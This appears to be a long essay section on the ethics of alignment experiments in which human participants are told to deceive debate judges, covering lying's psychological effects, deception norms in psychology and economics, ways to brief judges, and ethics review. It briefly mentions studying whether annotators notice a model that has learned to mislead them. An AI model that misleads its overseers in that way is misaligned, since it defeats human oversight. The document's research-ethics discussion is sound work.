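Lying might also damage a person's memory of the truth, and the effect seems to depend on the kind of lie. In experiments by Maria Zaragoza and colleagues, people watched a film clip and then had to answer questions about things it hadn't shown, even if they protested that they would be making it up. A week later, some of them remembered their inventions as part of the film. This happened more often when the interviewer had told them the invented answer was right.

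Those people were guessing under pressure, not trying to fool anyone. *When Lying Changes Memory for the Truth*, a 2018 review by Henry Otgaar and Alysha Baker, covers deliberate lies and distinguishes fabrication from denial. Someone who fabricates has to invent a detailed story and may later mistake it for a memory. Simply denying that something happened requires no invention, and its usual effect is forgetting, including forgetting that the event was ever discussed. Researchers have replicated both findings, though often in the same few laboratories.

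The quiz persuader who claimed to have read Darwin's letters was fabricating, and a New York consultant who said the story contained no evidence for the other side was denying. Most dishonest debaters quoted real passages and kept quiet about the rest, which is neither fabrication nor denial, so this research applies to them only loosely.

An hour is probably too short to distort a debater's memory of a story much, especially if they have the text open on the screen. A week is long enough for them to start remembering details they made up as part of the story. After six months and a couple of dozen stories, they will surely confuse some of the plots, and may do so in favour of the side they argued. This doesn't matter when the stories are science fiction, but it would if the material were real medical evidence and the debater later had to give someone advice.

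The New York practice of showing everyone the right answer after each session should help, because people learn that what they made up was wrong. A judge who says "you convinced me" comes closer to confirming what they made up.

### Whether one lie leads to another

The best-known evidence that small lies grow comes from an experiment that Tali Sharot's group at University College London published in 2016. Fifty-five volunteers advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some parts of the task they would earn more if the partner guessed too high, and they believed that the partner didn't know this. Nobody told them to lie. Over 60 rounds, their exaggeration grew when they stood to gain from it, but not when only the partner did.

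Twenty-five of the volunteers did the task in a brain scanner. Over successive rounds, regions involved in emotion responded less to a lie of a given size, which suggests that the volunteers had stopped minding. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist outside the group, told Scientific American (*Liar, Liar*) that the brain result needed to be repeated in a larger sample.

In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) looked for the same growth in a different task and didn't find it. They asked people to roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers supposedly earning more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. Forty people reported 90 rolls each, and their average fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, a drop that just missed statistical significance. In another experiment, 46 people reported 180 rolls each, again with no reliable rise.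 This held even when one random roll set the bonus, as one random round had in the jar experiment.

This wasn't a direct replication, because the die rollers had no partner to mislead and had to memorise strings of letters as they went, which itself made them lie less. Still, if lying reliably led to more lying, some sign of it should probably have appeared over 180 rolls. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) points out that escalation has had little empirical study, so it is too early to be confident either way.

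Research on dishonesty also has a poor replication record. Nineteen laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce a well-known finding that people cheat less after trying to list the Ten Commandments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Government agencies changed their forms because of another finding, that people report more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* found no effect in five variations on that experiment with 4,559 people or in a close repeat with 1,235, carried out with the original researchers.

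The journal later retracted the original signing paper because one of its datasets appeared to be fabricated. The jar experiment shares an author with that paper, which is one more reason for an independent team to repeat it, though it isn't evidence against the experiment.

Even if the jar result is right, it concerns lies people choose to tell for gain. A debater with an assigned side doesn't decide how often to lie, so they have less to escalate, but they can still escalate whatever they add to the assignment. A quiz persuader working for a bonus might begin by stressing convenient facts and end by inventing qualifications. Counting the invented credentials at each question in Liu and colleagues' data, from the first to the tenth, would show whether this happens.

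Excuses may matter too. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that justifying past misconduct encourages more of it, mainly among people for whom being moral is a less important part of who they are. In two of its studies the misconduct was imaginary. Participants told to deceive can say that the target agreed and the research is useful, which is an unusually good excuse and, at least during the session, a true one. The risk is that they get used to this excuse and apply it to people who have not agreed to be deceived.

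The jar and dice experiments cover a single sitting, so they provide some evidence about an hour of lying but can't show whether a week or six months of assigned lies makes anyone less honest outside the study.

### What it feels like

Arguing for something you reject is mildly unpleasant. The students who wrote in favour of higher fees reported more discomfort than the comparison group, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and felt more conflicted, by about 0.6. In the results of Vaidis and colleagues, students who were simply told to write could blame whoever gave the instruction, yet they felt just as uncomfortable as those reminded that they could refuse.

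An average can hide a few people who mind lying a great deal. Festinger and Carlsmith asked 51 students to mislead the woman in the waiting room. Three refused. Two told her that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. Another lied, then demanded her phone number so that he could call and explain, and wanted to wait until she had finished. Six of the 51 (about 12%) therefore wouldn't tell a trivial lie or tried to undo it. An announced game removes much of the reason for that distress, because a debate judge already knows that a debater may be lying.

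The woman in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment was also lying. She was a confederate, someone researchers hire to play a part, and she misled nearly 50 men, one after another. The researchers recorded what the men thought of the peg task but not what she thought of her job. She was closer to a paid persuader than the men were, because she knew the whole plan from the start.

The best recent evidence on everyday lies comes from *The costs of lying* (Preuter, Jaeger and Stel, 2024), which combines four studies with 783 participants. People who lied had lower self-esteem and more negative feelings than people who told the truth. This was true of both selfish lies and lies told to benefit someone else, according to PsyPost's *New research brings to light the psychological costs of lying* (2024). One study followed people from day to day. Their self-esteem dropped when they lied, but low self-esteem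 on one day didn't predict lying on the next, which is evidence against the idea that low self-esteem leads people to lie.

GOOD's *Want to Feel Healthier and Happier?* reported on an older, longer experiment in which Anita Kelly, a psychologist at the University of Notre Dame, followed 110 people for ten weeks after telling half of them to stop lying. Kelly concluded that lying takes a psychological and physical toll. But the people told to stop knew what they were supposed to do, and may have changed other habits or expected to feel better. Both projects also dealt with lies people told for their own reasons, often to people they knew, which give a person much more to feel guilty about than defending a wrong answer about a fictional spy.

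A participant may also learn something unwelcome about themselves, which research ethicists call inflicted insight. The standard example is Stanley Milgram's work on obedience in the early 1960s. Participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another volunteer. In the first version of the experiment, 65% went to the highest voltage, and they went home knowing this about themselves. In a later survey, 84% of former participants said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, which is reassuring, but a person can be glad to have taken part and still be troubled by what they did.

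Participants who are told to deceive might discover that they lie fluently or that they enjoyed it. The assignment reveals little about their character, but anything they added to it might reveal more. For example, someone who invents a credential to win a bonus may learn something unwelcome about themselves when they read the transcript.

Professional red-teamers, who pose as malicious users to find out whether an AI model will produce something harmful, are exposed for longer than experiment participants. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) argues that this work can damage their mental health, because they have to think and write as an abuser or extremist would and then read the model's replies. The paper compares them with actors, therapists, content moderators and conflict photographers, and borrows protective practices from those jobs. It doesn't establish how many red-teamers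 are harmed.

Like red-teamers, debaters play a role, but they usually don't work with horrible material. Their experience would be much closer to that of red-teamers if a debate study used questions about abuse or self-harm.

The evidence suggests that an hour of assigned lying makes most people slightly uneasy and that a few seriously object to it. A week might lower people's mood slightly, as in the day-to-day study, though the effect should be weaker when the lying is part of an announced game. The effects of six months are mostly guesswork. New York debaters were advised to hide their frustration, which suggests that some sessions were trying, but people also get frustrated when they are honest and losing.

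### Debating both sides

Americans have worried for more than a century about how arguing assigned sides affects young people. Theodore Roosevelt wrote in his 1913 autobiography that he was glad he had not done that kind of debating at Harvard. He wanted colleges to turn out people with convictions, not people who could argue for right or wrong as it suited them.

By the 1950s, students at debate tournaments routinely argued for a motion in one round and against it in the next. The dispute over this practice peaked that decade, after the controversy over recognising Communist China. Richard Murphy, who taught speech at the University of Illinois, objected in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He thought that speaking in public commits you to what you say, so students should study a question, make up their minds, and argue only for what they believe. Nicholas Cripe and other debate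 coaches replied that a tournament is an exercise in which everyone knows the sides are assigned, so nobody assumes that speakers believe what they argue.

Later defenders went further and claimed that the practice benefits students. Star Muir's *A Defense of the Ethics of Contemporary Debate* (1993) argues that it teaches tolerance, because you can't argue a position well without learning why people hold it. On this view, a conviction is worth more if it has survived an honest attempt to argue the opposite.

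The tournament surveys give this some support. At the online events, debaters could think of 2.8 arguments for the opposing side before a debate and 3.5 after it. Before the debates, people whose politics matched a motion rated the facts supporting it 4.6 percentage points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points. So an hour's debate weakened debaters' loyalty to their own politics but not to the side they had been randomly assigned. The surveys had no comparison group that skipped the debate, and a single tournament can't show whether the tolerance lasts.

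Muir's argument also applies poorly to alignment experiments, because it assumes that both sides deserve a hearing. A student who argued for recognising Communist China might have learned why sensible people favoured it, but a participant who argues that Darwin sailed on the *Terrier* can't learn why people believe that, because nobody does. Participants might still gain judgment, since someone who has misled a judge with a genuine quotation may be quicker to ask what a quotation leaves out. The New York results can't show whether this happens, because nobody there signed up only to judge.

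The same skill could serve a worse purpose, but it is hard to say whether it transfers. In *Learning to Lie*, Bram Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) had 42 people answer simple questions by pressing keys, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, as instructed. Those who practised lying more often got better at it, but afterwards the improvement held only for the questions they had practised. The experiment is more relevant than most because the lies were assigned. It suggests that an hour's practice won't make anyone better at lying in general, though pressing a key is very different from persuading someone.

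Six months of coaching could teach participants skills they can use outside the study. The New York consultants' selective quotations and shows of cooperation, for example, would work just as well in an office email. Schwardmann and colleagues mention that Jimmy Carter, Margaret Thatcher, Nancy Pelosi and Boris Johnson all belonged to debating societies, but these examples don't settle what debating does to people. Most participants already know how to leave things out, and ten or so dishonest sessions probably add little skill. This is a guess, since testing it would require a follow-up outside the study.

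### What nobody asked the debaters

The four studies in which researchers assigned people wrong answers don't report following up with the deceivers after their last session. The published accounts include no measure of changes in the deceivers' mood, their memory of the truth a month later, or their willingness to lie elsewhere. Jones and colleagues could have tested self-persuasion directly by asking their persuaders the initial questions again, once after the arguing and once a week later.

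Such measurements need a comparison group, because six months of any competitive, tiring work could change someone's mood. The natural choice is people who debate just as often but always defend the right answer, a group the New York study did not have.

The other difficulty is sample size. A researcher needs about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the size of the shift among the students who wrote about tuition fees. Liu and colleagues' 354 human persuaders, split in half, would have been just enough, but they lied for half an hour. Only 19 people did so for six months. That is too few to establish the average effect, though asking them how they are would still reveal whether one of them was having a bad time.

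## Choosing a design: the dispute between psychology and economics

The researcher has to decide what to tell the judge about the study before a debater says anything false. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how truthful researchers must be when they describe a study to participants. Psychologists may mislead participants if they have a good reason and explain the deception afterwards, but experimental economists, who pay people to bargain, trade or share money in a laboratory, are almost never allowed to.

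Most alignment studies with an instructed deceiver can satisfy both psychologists and economists, because the economists' rule restricts what researchers tell participants, not what participants tell each other. The difficult cases are studies in which the target doesn't know that the researcher has asked someone to mislead them.

### Two rules and the reasons for them

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only when a study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* (2008) found that 63 of the 117 studies published in one leading social psychology journal in 2002 had deceived participants, even though the code seems to make deception a last resort. They attribute this partly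 to incentives, since deception is often cheaper and more convenient than the alternatives, and the researcher who benefits from it also decides whether to propose it.

Economists, by contrast, banned deception. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), traces the ban to two founders of experimental economics, Vernon Smith and Charles Plott. Smith later wrote that his real reason was that deception is immoral, but most economists defend the ban on practical grounds.

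One reason economists object to deceiving participants is that they lose control of an experiment if participants don't believe the instructions. Suppose an economist gives you $10 and asks how much you want to share with a stranger in another room. If you suspect that there is no stranger, you have no reason to share anything, and the economist will mistake your suspicion for selfishness.

Economists also object to deception because researchers share participants' trust. Deceiving people can make an experiment more convenient for one researcher, but colleagues who later recruit the same people get participants who doubt what they read. The field's main journal, *Experimental Economics*, doesn't consider papers that involve deception. The economist Tim Cason, a former editor, used to joke that the journal might publish one such paper but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.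 *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), which applies the economists' norm to experiments on people and AI, notes that some journals reject papers that use deception without sending them to reviewers.

Psychologists reply that they can't study some things without deceiving participants. Emergencies are too rare to wait for, so researchers who want to know when bystanders help have to stage one. People also behave better when they know what a researcher is looking for. For example, they give in to peer pressure less when they know the experiment is about it. Psychologists also say that few participants resent having been deceived.

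Economists have a good answer to the first point, at least in some cases. Shane Bonetti, who wanted economists to lift their ban on deception, cited an experiment on contributions to a common fund as a prime example of a study that needed it. The researcher in that experiment invented the other players' contributions. The economist Nicholas Bardsley later ran a version without lying. He told participants that some of the situations they would face were fictitious and that only the real one would affect their pay, but not which one it was, so they had good reason to treat every situation as real. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, cite this as evidence that researchers who can't lie will think of a better method.

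Debate works in much the same way as the honest design Bardsley invented, because the judge has to take both sides seriously. A researcher who tests debate on informed judges therefore doesn't need to invent a design of this kind.

### What deception does to later participants

The evidence on whether participants resent being deceived is mixed. In some studies, deceived participants said they enjoyed the experiment more and found it less boring than those who hadn't been deceived. In another, only the deceived participants were annoyed and called the experiment worthless. One survey of students, often cited as showing that deceived participants had a better time, also found that 20% had been in an experiment that left them feeling, for instance, humiliated, very angry or very wrongly deceived.

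Economists worry more about suspicion than resentment, because a participant who doesn't believe the instructions spoils the data even if they don't mind being deceived. Ortmann and Hertwig looked at conformity experiments, in which actors posing as participants give obviously wrong answers so that researchers can see whether the real participant goes along. Until the mid-1960s, about 10% of participants reported suspecting a trick. Between 1967 and 1973, after deception had become much more common in social psychology, 40% to 60% did.

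Suspicious participants also went along with the actors less often than unsuspicious ones in 10 of the 14 conformity studies that compared them. Where Hertwig and Ortmann could calculate the size of the difference, it was medium to large. The other four studies found no clear difference. But independent-minded people may be both quicker to suspect a trick and slower to follow a crowd, so suspicion may not have caused all of the difference.

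A more useful set of eight experiments deliberately made participants suspicious. Telling them that deception sometimes happens in research usually didn't change their behaviour, but telling them that it would happen in this study, or tipping them off about the study's real purpose, usually did. So participants take some account of a warning if it is specific enough. The studies date mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s and none involved debates, but they are the closest evidence Ortmann and Hertwig offer on how a warned judge might behave.

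The review only partly supports the argument about shared trust. People who had been deceived expected more deception in future, and sometimes behaved differently in later experiments, especially ones that resembled the first. But Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence that merely hearing about deception has the same effect. A vivid exception occurred during a mock jury experiment in the 1980s, when a participant had a real epileptic seizure and three of the other five wondered whether the researchers had staged it. Two looked around for hidden observers even as they helped, and the only person who went to help at once had never taken a psychology course.

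Psychologists may have avoided much of the damage by constantly recruiting new students. In one survey of American psychology departments, 93% drew participants from introductory courses, whose students had had little time to take part in deceptive studies. Alignment researchers who recruit on Prolific don't have this protection, since the same people can take part in studies for years.

### Deceived in one study, invited to the next

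*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) reports the best direct test of the shared-trust argument. The researchers recruited 261 people from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that normally bans deception. Everyone played a game in which one player could send money to another, the researchers tripled it, and the second player chose how much to return. In half of the ten sessions, the partners were real people. In the other half, the researchers told participants that their partners were real, but a computer programmed to imitate earlier players made the partners' decisions. The deceived participants learned the truth before going home.

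Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation to a new study from a different researcher. Of those deceived, 51% came back, compared with 58% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. But deceived women were less likely to return than other women (43% compared with 66%), while deceived men were more likely to return than other men (65% compared with 48%).

The deceived participants who returned behaved much like those who had not been deceived. They kept about the same amount when asked to share $20, and cooperated about as often in a cooperation game. The clearest difference was in a set of choices between safer and riskier lotteries, where nine of the 65 deceived participants chose inconsistently, compared with two of the 77 others. Jamison and colleagues suspect that they had stopped taking the task seriously.

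The researchers made many comparisons, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, only the results for women held up. When they showed the findings to psychologists and economists, both groups thought the data supported what they already believed. Gneezy writes that significantly fewer deceived participants returned, which is true of women but not of the participants as a whole.

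This experiment is especially relevant because alignment researchers may be tempted to tell the same lie, for example by passing an AI off as a person in a study comparing human and AI persuaders. If the lie discourages more women than men from returning, the next researcher at the laboratory gets a different mix of participants, even if those who return behave well.

Newer studies are more reassuring about behaviour. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study by Krasnow and colleagues that measured suspicion and behaviour in four common economic tasks. Suspicious participants behaved like everyone else, and the analysis favoured no effect over an effect by more than 30 to 1. Having been deceived before didn't predict suspicion. But the study couldn't detect people who had minded being deceived and stopped volunteering. Jamison and colleagues were able to detect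 such dropouts because they knew whom they had deceived and invited all of them back.

The other recent test, *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, used more than 2,000 online workers in two experiments. They tossed coins or rolled dice and reported results that determined their pay, so they could cheat. Misleading them about the purpose of the study made no difference to how honestly they reported. This is good evidence about the most common kind of deception in psychology, but it doesn't show how people would react to learning that their friendly partner had been paid to mislead them.

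These results suggest that a single deception does modest damage to later research, mainly by changing who takes part. The economists' ban is therefore a sensible precaution for a laboratory that reuses its participants, but this damage is a fairly weak reason to forbid one well-justified study. The moral objection to deceiving people who haven't agreed to it doesn't depend on these results.

### Where economists draw the line

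Economists firmly ban deception but don't fully agree on what counts as deceptive. Most agree that telling participants something false is deception and that not telling them the hypothesis isn't. Between the two are many practices that some economists use and others would reject. Gneezy draws on a survey in which 756 experimental economists rated seven of these practices from 1 (not deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). A separate group of 445 students from laboratories that ban deception did the same.

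The economists were most troubled by researchers using actors or scripted computers without telling participants, which they rated 5.3 on average. Relying on participants to misread the instructions came second, at 4.8. The economists were fairly unconcerned, at 3.2, about using people's answers in ways the researchers hadn't mentioned. Students were less troubled than economists by the hidden actors and computers, at 4.2, but more troubled by researchers not telling people they were in an experiment.

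The students' other answers count against the argument about shared trust. Only 27% knew their own laboratory had a policy against deception, and only 21% thought it never deceived anyone, so most of these participants were unaware of the reputation economists have spent decades protecting. A quarter of the students said they would take part less often if they knew the laboratory was deceiving them.

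Economists also make exceptions. In audit studies, which test for discrimination, research assistants pretend to shop for a car or apply for a job. They lie to salespeople who never agreed to take part and who lose time they could have spent on real customers. Yet economists publish this work, presumably because researchers would learn very little if the salespeople knew they were being tested for racism.

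In *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, the philosopher Gil Hersch argues that economists can't justify banning only lies on the grounds that deception makes participants stop believing researchers. A true but misleading instruction should be nearly as bad, since people feel fooled either way. This criticism is fair, and it gives researchers reason to doubt that a carefully worded half-truth will keep a study within the rules.

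Gneezy would loosen the ban on deception for online studies but keep it in physical laboratories, which have a reputation to protect. Online participants take part in studies from every field and can't tell which researchers follow which rules, so economists would promise only that they won't state outright falsehoods. Gneezy also likes the idea of an online platform whose rules against deception every participant knows. Such a platform would suit alignment researchers, who recruit heavily online and mostly have no need to lie.

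### Lying games

Economists who refuse to lie to participants still run experiments in which participants can lie to each other. In a game that Gneezy introduced in 2005, one player, the sender, knows how much each of two options would pay both players. The sender tells the other player, the receiver, which option is better for the receiver, and this message can be false. The receiver, who doesn't know the amounts, then chooses an option. Senders lied more when they stood to gain more, and less when the lie would cost the receiver more.

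Many economists have since used versions of the game. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) added an observer who gained from the same lies as the sender. Senders lied about as often whether or not the observer knew who they were, and whether or not the observer could expose the lie to the receiver. The paper appeared in the journal of the Economic Science Association, the experimental economists' society, which shows that the ban has little to do with lying as such.

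In another lying game, *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist et al., 2009) found that people lied least when they could word their messages freely. Debaters also write their own arguments. If they reacted the same way, a researcher who let them choose whether to lie might observe few lies. This is a practical reason to assign someone the wrong answer instead of merely rewarding deception.

In lying games such as Gneezy's, senders decide for themselves whether to lie, but a participant instructed to deceive lies because the researcher asked, so the researcher seems to be deceiving the other participant indirectly. Conformity experiments use actors in the same way, and economists rate the use of such actors as the most deceptive of the seven practices.

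The judge knows the rules in an honest debate study but not in one that uses hidden actors. The New York judges had a true account of the situation, while the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues didn't know that the researchers had assigned their advisor an answer. Most economists would probably accept the New York study and reject the one with the advisor. The quiz by Liu and colleagues is harder to classify, because a strict reviewer could ask whether the researchers were counting on people to read its vague warning without suspicion.

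### The participant who played the experimenter

*Studying deception without deceiving participants* (Alberti and Güth, 2012) reports an experiment in Jena, Germany, that tested how far researchers can go by letting participants do the deceiving. Participants were in groups of three. The allocator decided how much of €8 or €24 to offer the recipient. The third participant played the experimenter and received €15, from which they were supposed to pay the other two €5 each for turning up.

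The participant playing the experimenter could also secretly drop the recipient from the game, keeping the recipient's €5 and whatever the allocator had offered. Of the 51 people with this option, 46 took it. Their allocators thought they were sharing with a recipient but were giving money to the participant running the game.

Alberti and Güth then told the allocators and recipients that the option had existed, and had them play again without it. Allocators' average offer from the €24 hardly changed, going from €6.90 to €7.18, and recipients' demands didn't change significantly either. This is weak evidence that trust was unharmed, because the players hadn't yet learned whether the person playing the experimenter had used the option, and they knew it was gone in the second round.

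Although a participant took the money, the researchers gave recipients a false description of the rules. Their written instructions promised recipients the €5 fee plus any offer they had been willing to accept. In 46 groups, recipients had no chance of receiving the offer in the first round, and they got the fee only because the researchers quietly paid it. The researchers are too generous to themselves when they say that they left something out but told no lies about the role of the participant playing the experimenter.

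Alberti and Güth compare their method to a firm avoiding blame for unfair wages by hiring through a subcontractor. They conclude that a ban on deception should cover everyone involved, not just the researchers. If economists adopted that rule, they would have to give up lying games, and alignment researchers would have to give up human debaters. A narrower rule fits the problem better. It lets participants say false things within the game but requires the researcher to describe the game truthfully.

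A target can still have a bad experience under that rule. Hertwig and Ortmann cite bargaining experiments in which people deceived by another player wanted less to do with the deceiver, and some gave up money to punish them. Economists allow lying games because these leave trust in the researcher intact, but they haven't shown that everyone is happy afterward.

### One debate, four ways to brief the judge

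Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people find the right answer by reading a debate about a short story. Two participants debate, both knowing which of them is defending the wrong answer, and a third judges. The researcher could brief the judge in four ways.

| Design | What the judge hears beforehand | What the researcher learns | What is lost | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
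| Rules fully known | "We have asked one debater to defend the wrong answer, and that debater may lie." | How well people on their guard find the truth | How people judge when they suspect nothing | Few people, apart from those who oppose all lying |
| General warning | "Speakers may mislead you." | How people judge with a vague caution, like those on many AI products | Knowledge of what each judge took the warning to mean | Judges who feel that nobody really told them, and economists who share Hersch's view |
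| Authorized deception | "We will tell you something false about this study and correct it at the end." The researcher then says that both debaters believe their own answers. | How people judge debaters they mostly think are sincere | Judges who decline, and the attention of those who spend the debate looking for the trick | Economists, because the researcher still lies |
| Concealment | "Two people will discuss a story." | How unsuspecting people judge | The judge's agreement to hear falsehoods, and perhaps some trust in later studies | Economists, many ethics committees and some of the judges |

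For most tests of debate, the researcher should explain the rules fully. Debate is meant to help a judge who knows that one side may be lying, so a study with unsuspecting judges would test something else. The usual worry is that warned judges become too suspicious. This matters less in a debate, because a judge who distrusts both debaters equally still has to choose one of their answers, and the distrust doesn't favour either.

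In a consultancy, suspicion makes judges more likely to reject the consultant's answer. Suppose a blunt warning makes them do so 10 percentage points more often, whether the answer is right or wrong. Their accuracy will rise by 10 points with dishonest consultants and fall by 10 points with honest ones. If half the consultants are honest, overall accuracy won't change. A researcher who looked only at the dishonest sessions would wrongly conclude that the warning had made judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy studies should therefore report honest and dishonest sessions separately.

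A general warning may not protect judges, even if it doesn't disturb the results. In the old experiments that found no effect from vague warnings, participants may have already expected some deception and learned nothing new from the warning, or they may have ignored it, in which case it didn't protect them. The researcher can find out by asking judges, before the debate starts, what they think the speakers have been asked to do. If half of them say "give their honest opinion", the warning has failed, even if it was accurate.

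Authorized deception is better than concealment because judges have at least agreed to be misled about something, but it may not produce the unsuspecting judges the researcher wants. In the experiments that Ortmann and Hertwig reviewed, people changed their behaviour when told they would definitely be deceived, but not when told they might be. A more honest request for permission is therefore likely to make judges behave less naturally. Shen and colleagues' vaguer consent form may have kept participants from looking for hidden incentives, but it also told them less about what they were accepting.

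That leaves concealment for questions about unsuspecting people, such as whether annotators notice a model that has learned to mislead them. Even then, the researcher can't be sure that the judges suspect nothing. In one experiment that Ortmann and Hertwig describe, an accomplice told participants about the study beforehand, and about 30% to 80% of them, depending on the condition, later denied having known anything. Asking judges afterwards whether they suspected anything will therefore miss some who did.

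By borrowing Bardsley's idea, the researcher can often avoid most of the suspicion among judges without telling them anything false. Judges could be told that in a few sessions one of the speakers has instructions to mislead, and that in the rest everybody is sincere, but not which sessions are which. If only one session in ten involves deception, a judge has little reason to suspect any particular speaker. The drawback is that collecting 50 deceptive sessions this way means running 500.

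A researcher who can't decide how much to tell judges could randomly assign them to receive either the full rules or the general warning, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy would take about 290 judges in each group if each judged one debate, which is a large but not unreasonable number for online research. If the two groups were equally accurate, later researchers would have no scientific reason to use the general warning instead of the full rules.

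## Getting the study through ethics review

An open debate, in which everyone knows that one side will argue for a wrong answer, is among the easier studies to get approved by an ethics committee. Approval is much harder to get for a study that hides the deception from its targets. Some research teams are not required to ask a committee at all. Before writing an application, the researcher needs to know whether the study counts as research on human subjects, who has to review it, and how thoroughly.

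In the United States, the requirements for ethics review come from the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people. Agencies last revised it substantially in 2017, and that version was still current in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

### Who counts as a human subject

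Section 46.102 of the rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). It defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living person is also a human subject if a researcher uses their identifiable private information, even if the two never meet.

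Quiz takers and debate judges clearly fit the definition, because the researcher wants to know how well they tell truth from falsehood. Employed debaters probably fit too. The definition has no exception for employees, and Michael and colleagues analysed how their dishonest consultants kept evidence from judges, which is information about the consultants. Employment also gives a committee another concern, since staff may find it awkward to refuse a task their employer wants done.

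The definition doesn't mention researchers who take part in their own studies, as some did in the New York debates. Universities differ in how they handle this, so it is safest to ask the ethics board. Researchers who helped design a debate understand it, but junior ones may not feel able to refuse when a supervisor needs a debater.

A company that runs debates only to find faults in its own product may not be doing research in this sense, because it isn't trying to produce general knowledge. That argument is harder to make for OpenAI's team, which later published what it learned about debate as a method.

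Annotators are the difficult case, and researchers disagree about whether they count as human subjects. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Boaz Shmueli and colleagues criticise researchers in language processing for often assuming that research ethics rules don't cover crowdworkers. Labelling tasks can expose workers to psychological harm and loss of privacy as well as low pay, they argue, and ethics committees should decide workers' status. Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London reply, in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, that the answer depends on the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. A worker who labels a photograph as a cat supplies information about the photograph, so if the researcher analyses only the photographs, the worker is closer to a laboratory assistant than to a subject.

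Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the text, though it produces some odd results. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three AI safety researchers label 2,200 samples of AI models' written reasoning as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. They also calculated how often the three agreed, but only to show that the labels were reliable, so the information was mainly about the samples. If they had studied whether tired annotators miss more hidden risks, the same three people would have been human subjects, even though the work would have been the same and reading harmful text just as unpleasant.

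Kaushik and colleagues also noticed a loophole. One team can collect labels, remove the workers' names and publish the data, and a second team can then study the workers' behaviour. Ethics review might not be required for either team, because the first wasn't studying the workers and the second never interacted with them and can't identify them. A published collection of debates with a code number for each speaker could be used this way to study which speakers lie best. A researcher who expects the data to be used like this should tell the debaters, whether or not they officially count as human subjects.

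Asking a committee is often quicker than winning this argument. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether AI models give practical help or only comfort. They scored all 4,134 answers themselves and recruited outside raters on Prolific to check 191. Those raters were arguably supplying information about the answers rather than about themselves. Ariel and Laban still got approval for the outside rating study from a departmental ethics committee, and informed consent from the raters.

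### Who has to review it

The Common Rule covers research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. University teams with a National Science Foundation grant have to follow it, and so do federal employees running an experiment for their agency. A company or nonprofit spending its own money generally doesn't, unless some other law applies. Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. Many universities also review studies without federal funding.

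Much alignment research happens where no US federal rule requires review by an ethics committee. OpenAI could have run its 2019 debates without such a review. British law has no general equivalent of the US Common Rule for behavioural research. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can follow the government's ethics guidance for social researchers or submit a study to a partner university's ethics committee.

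A company can pay an independent IRB for a proper review, and the Common Rule lets institutions rely on boards they don't run. If the company sets up its own committee, the federal requirements are a good test of whether that committee is serious. An IRB needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns aren't scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Nobody may take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, so approval from the head of the team that wants the results falls well short of these requirements.

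Conferences put some pressure on researchers whom the law doesn't cover. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, makes authors complete a checklist. In recent years, authors have had to state whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers told participants about those risks, and whether an IRB or its equivalent approved the work. But authors complete the checklist after the experiment is over, and they can answer that these questions don't apply. A team that considers its debaters staff rather than participants could give that answer in good faith.

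### Exempt, expedited or full review

The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research from most of its requirements. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" suits alignment studies best. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect on anyone. The researcher must also have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and deciding how to split a small amount of cash.

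Participants must be adults who agree beforehand, which excludes a 17-year-old student. The researcher may collect only spoken or written answers, typed data, or recordings. The data must be anonymous or harmless to the participant if leaked; otherwise, a committee must check how the researcher protects it. For example, a leaked transcript of a named debater inventing a medical degree might harm that debater.

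The exemption has a further condition if researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study. Participants must have agreed to take part after being told that they will be unaware of these things or misled about them.

A study that deceives participants can be exempt only if they agree to be deceived, but their agreement isn't enough. An HHS advisory committee gave examples in recommendations published by HHS (2017). In one, restaurant customers agree to a survey and are told that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The researchers secretly vary whether the bill suggests a tip. The committee thought this study was exempt. In another, students agree to a study of a dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding something, and a member of the research team poses as a date and rejects them. The committee thought this study was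 not exempt, because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated even after learning the truth.

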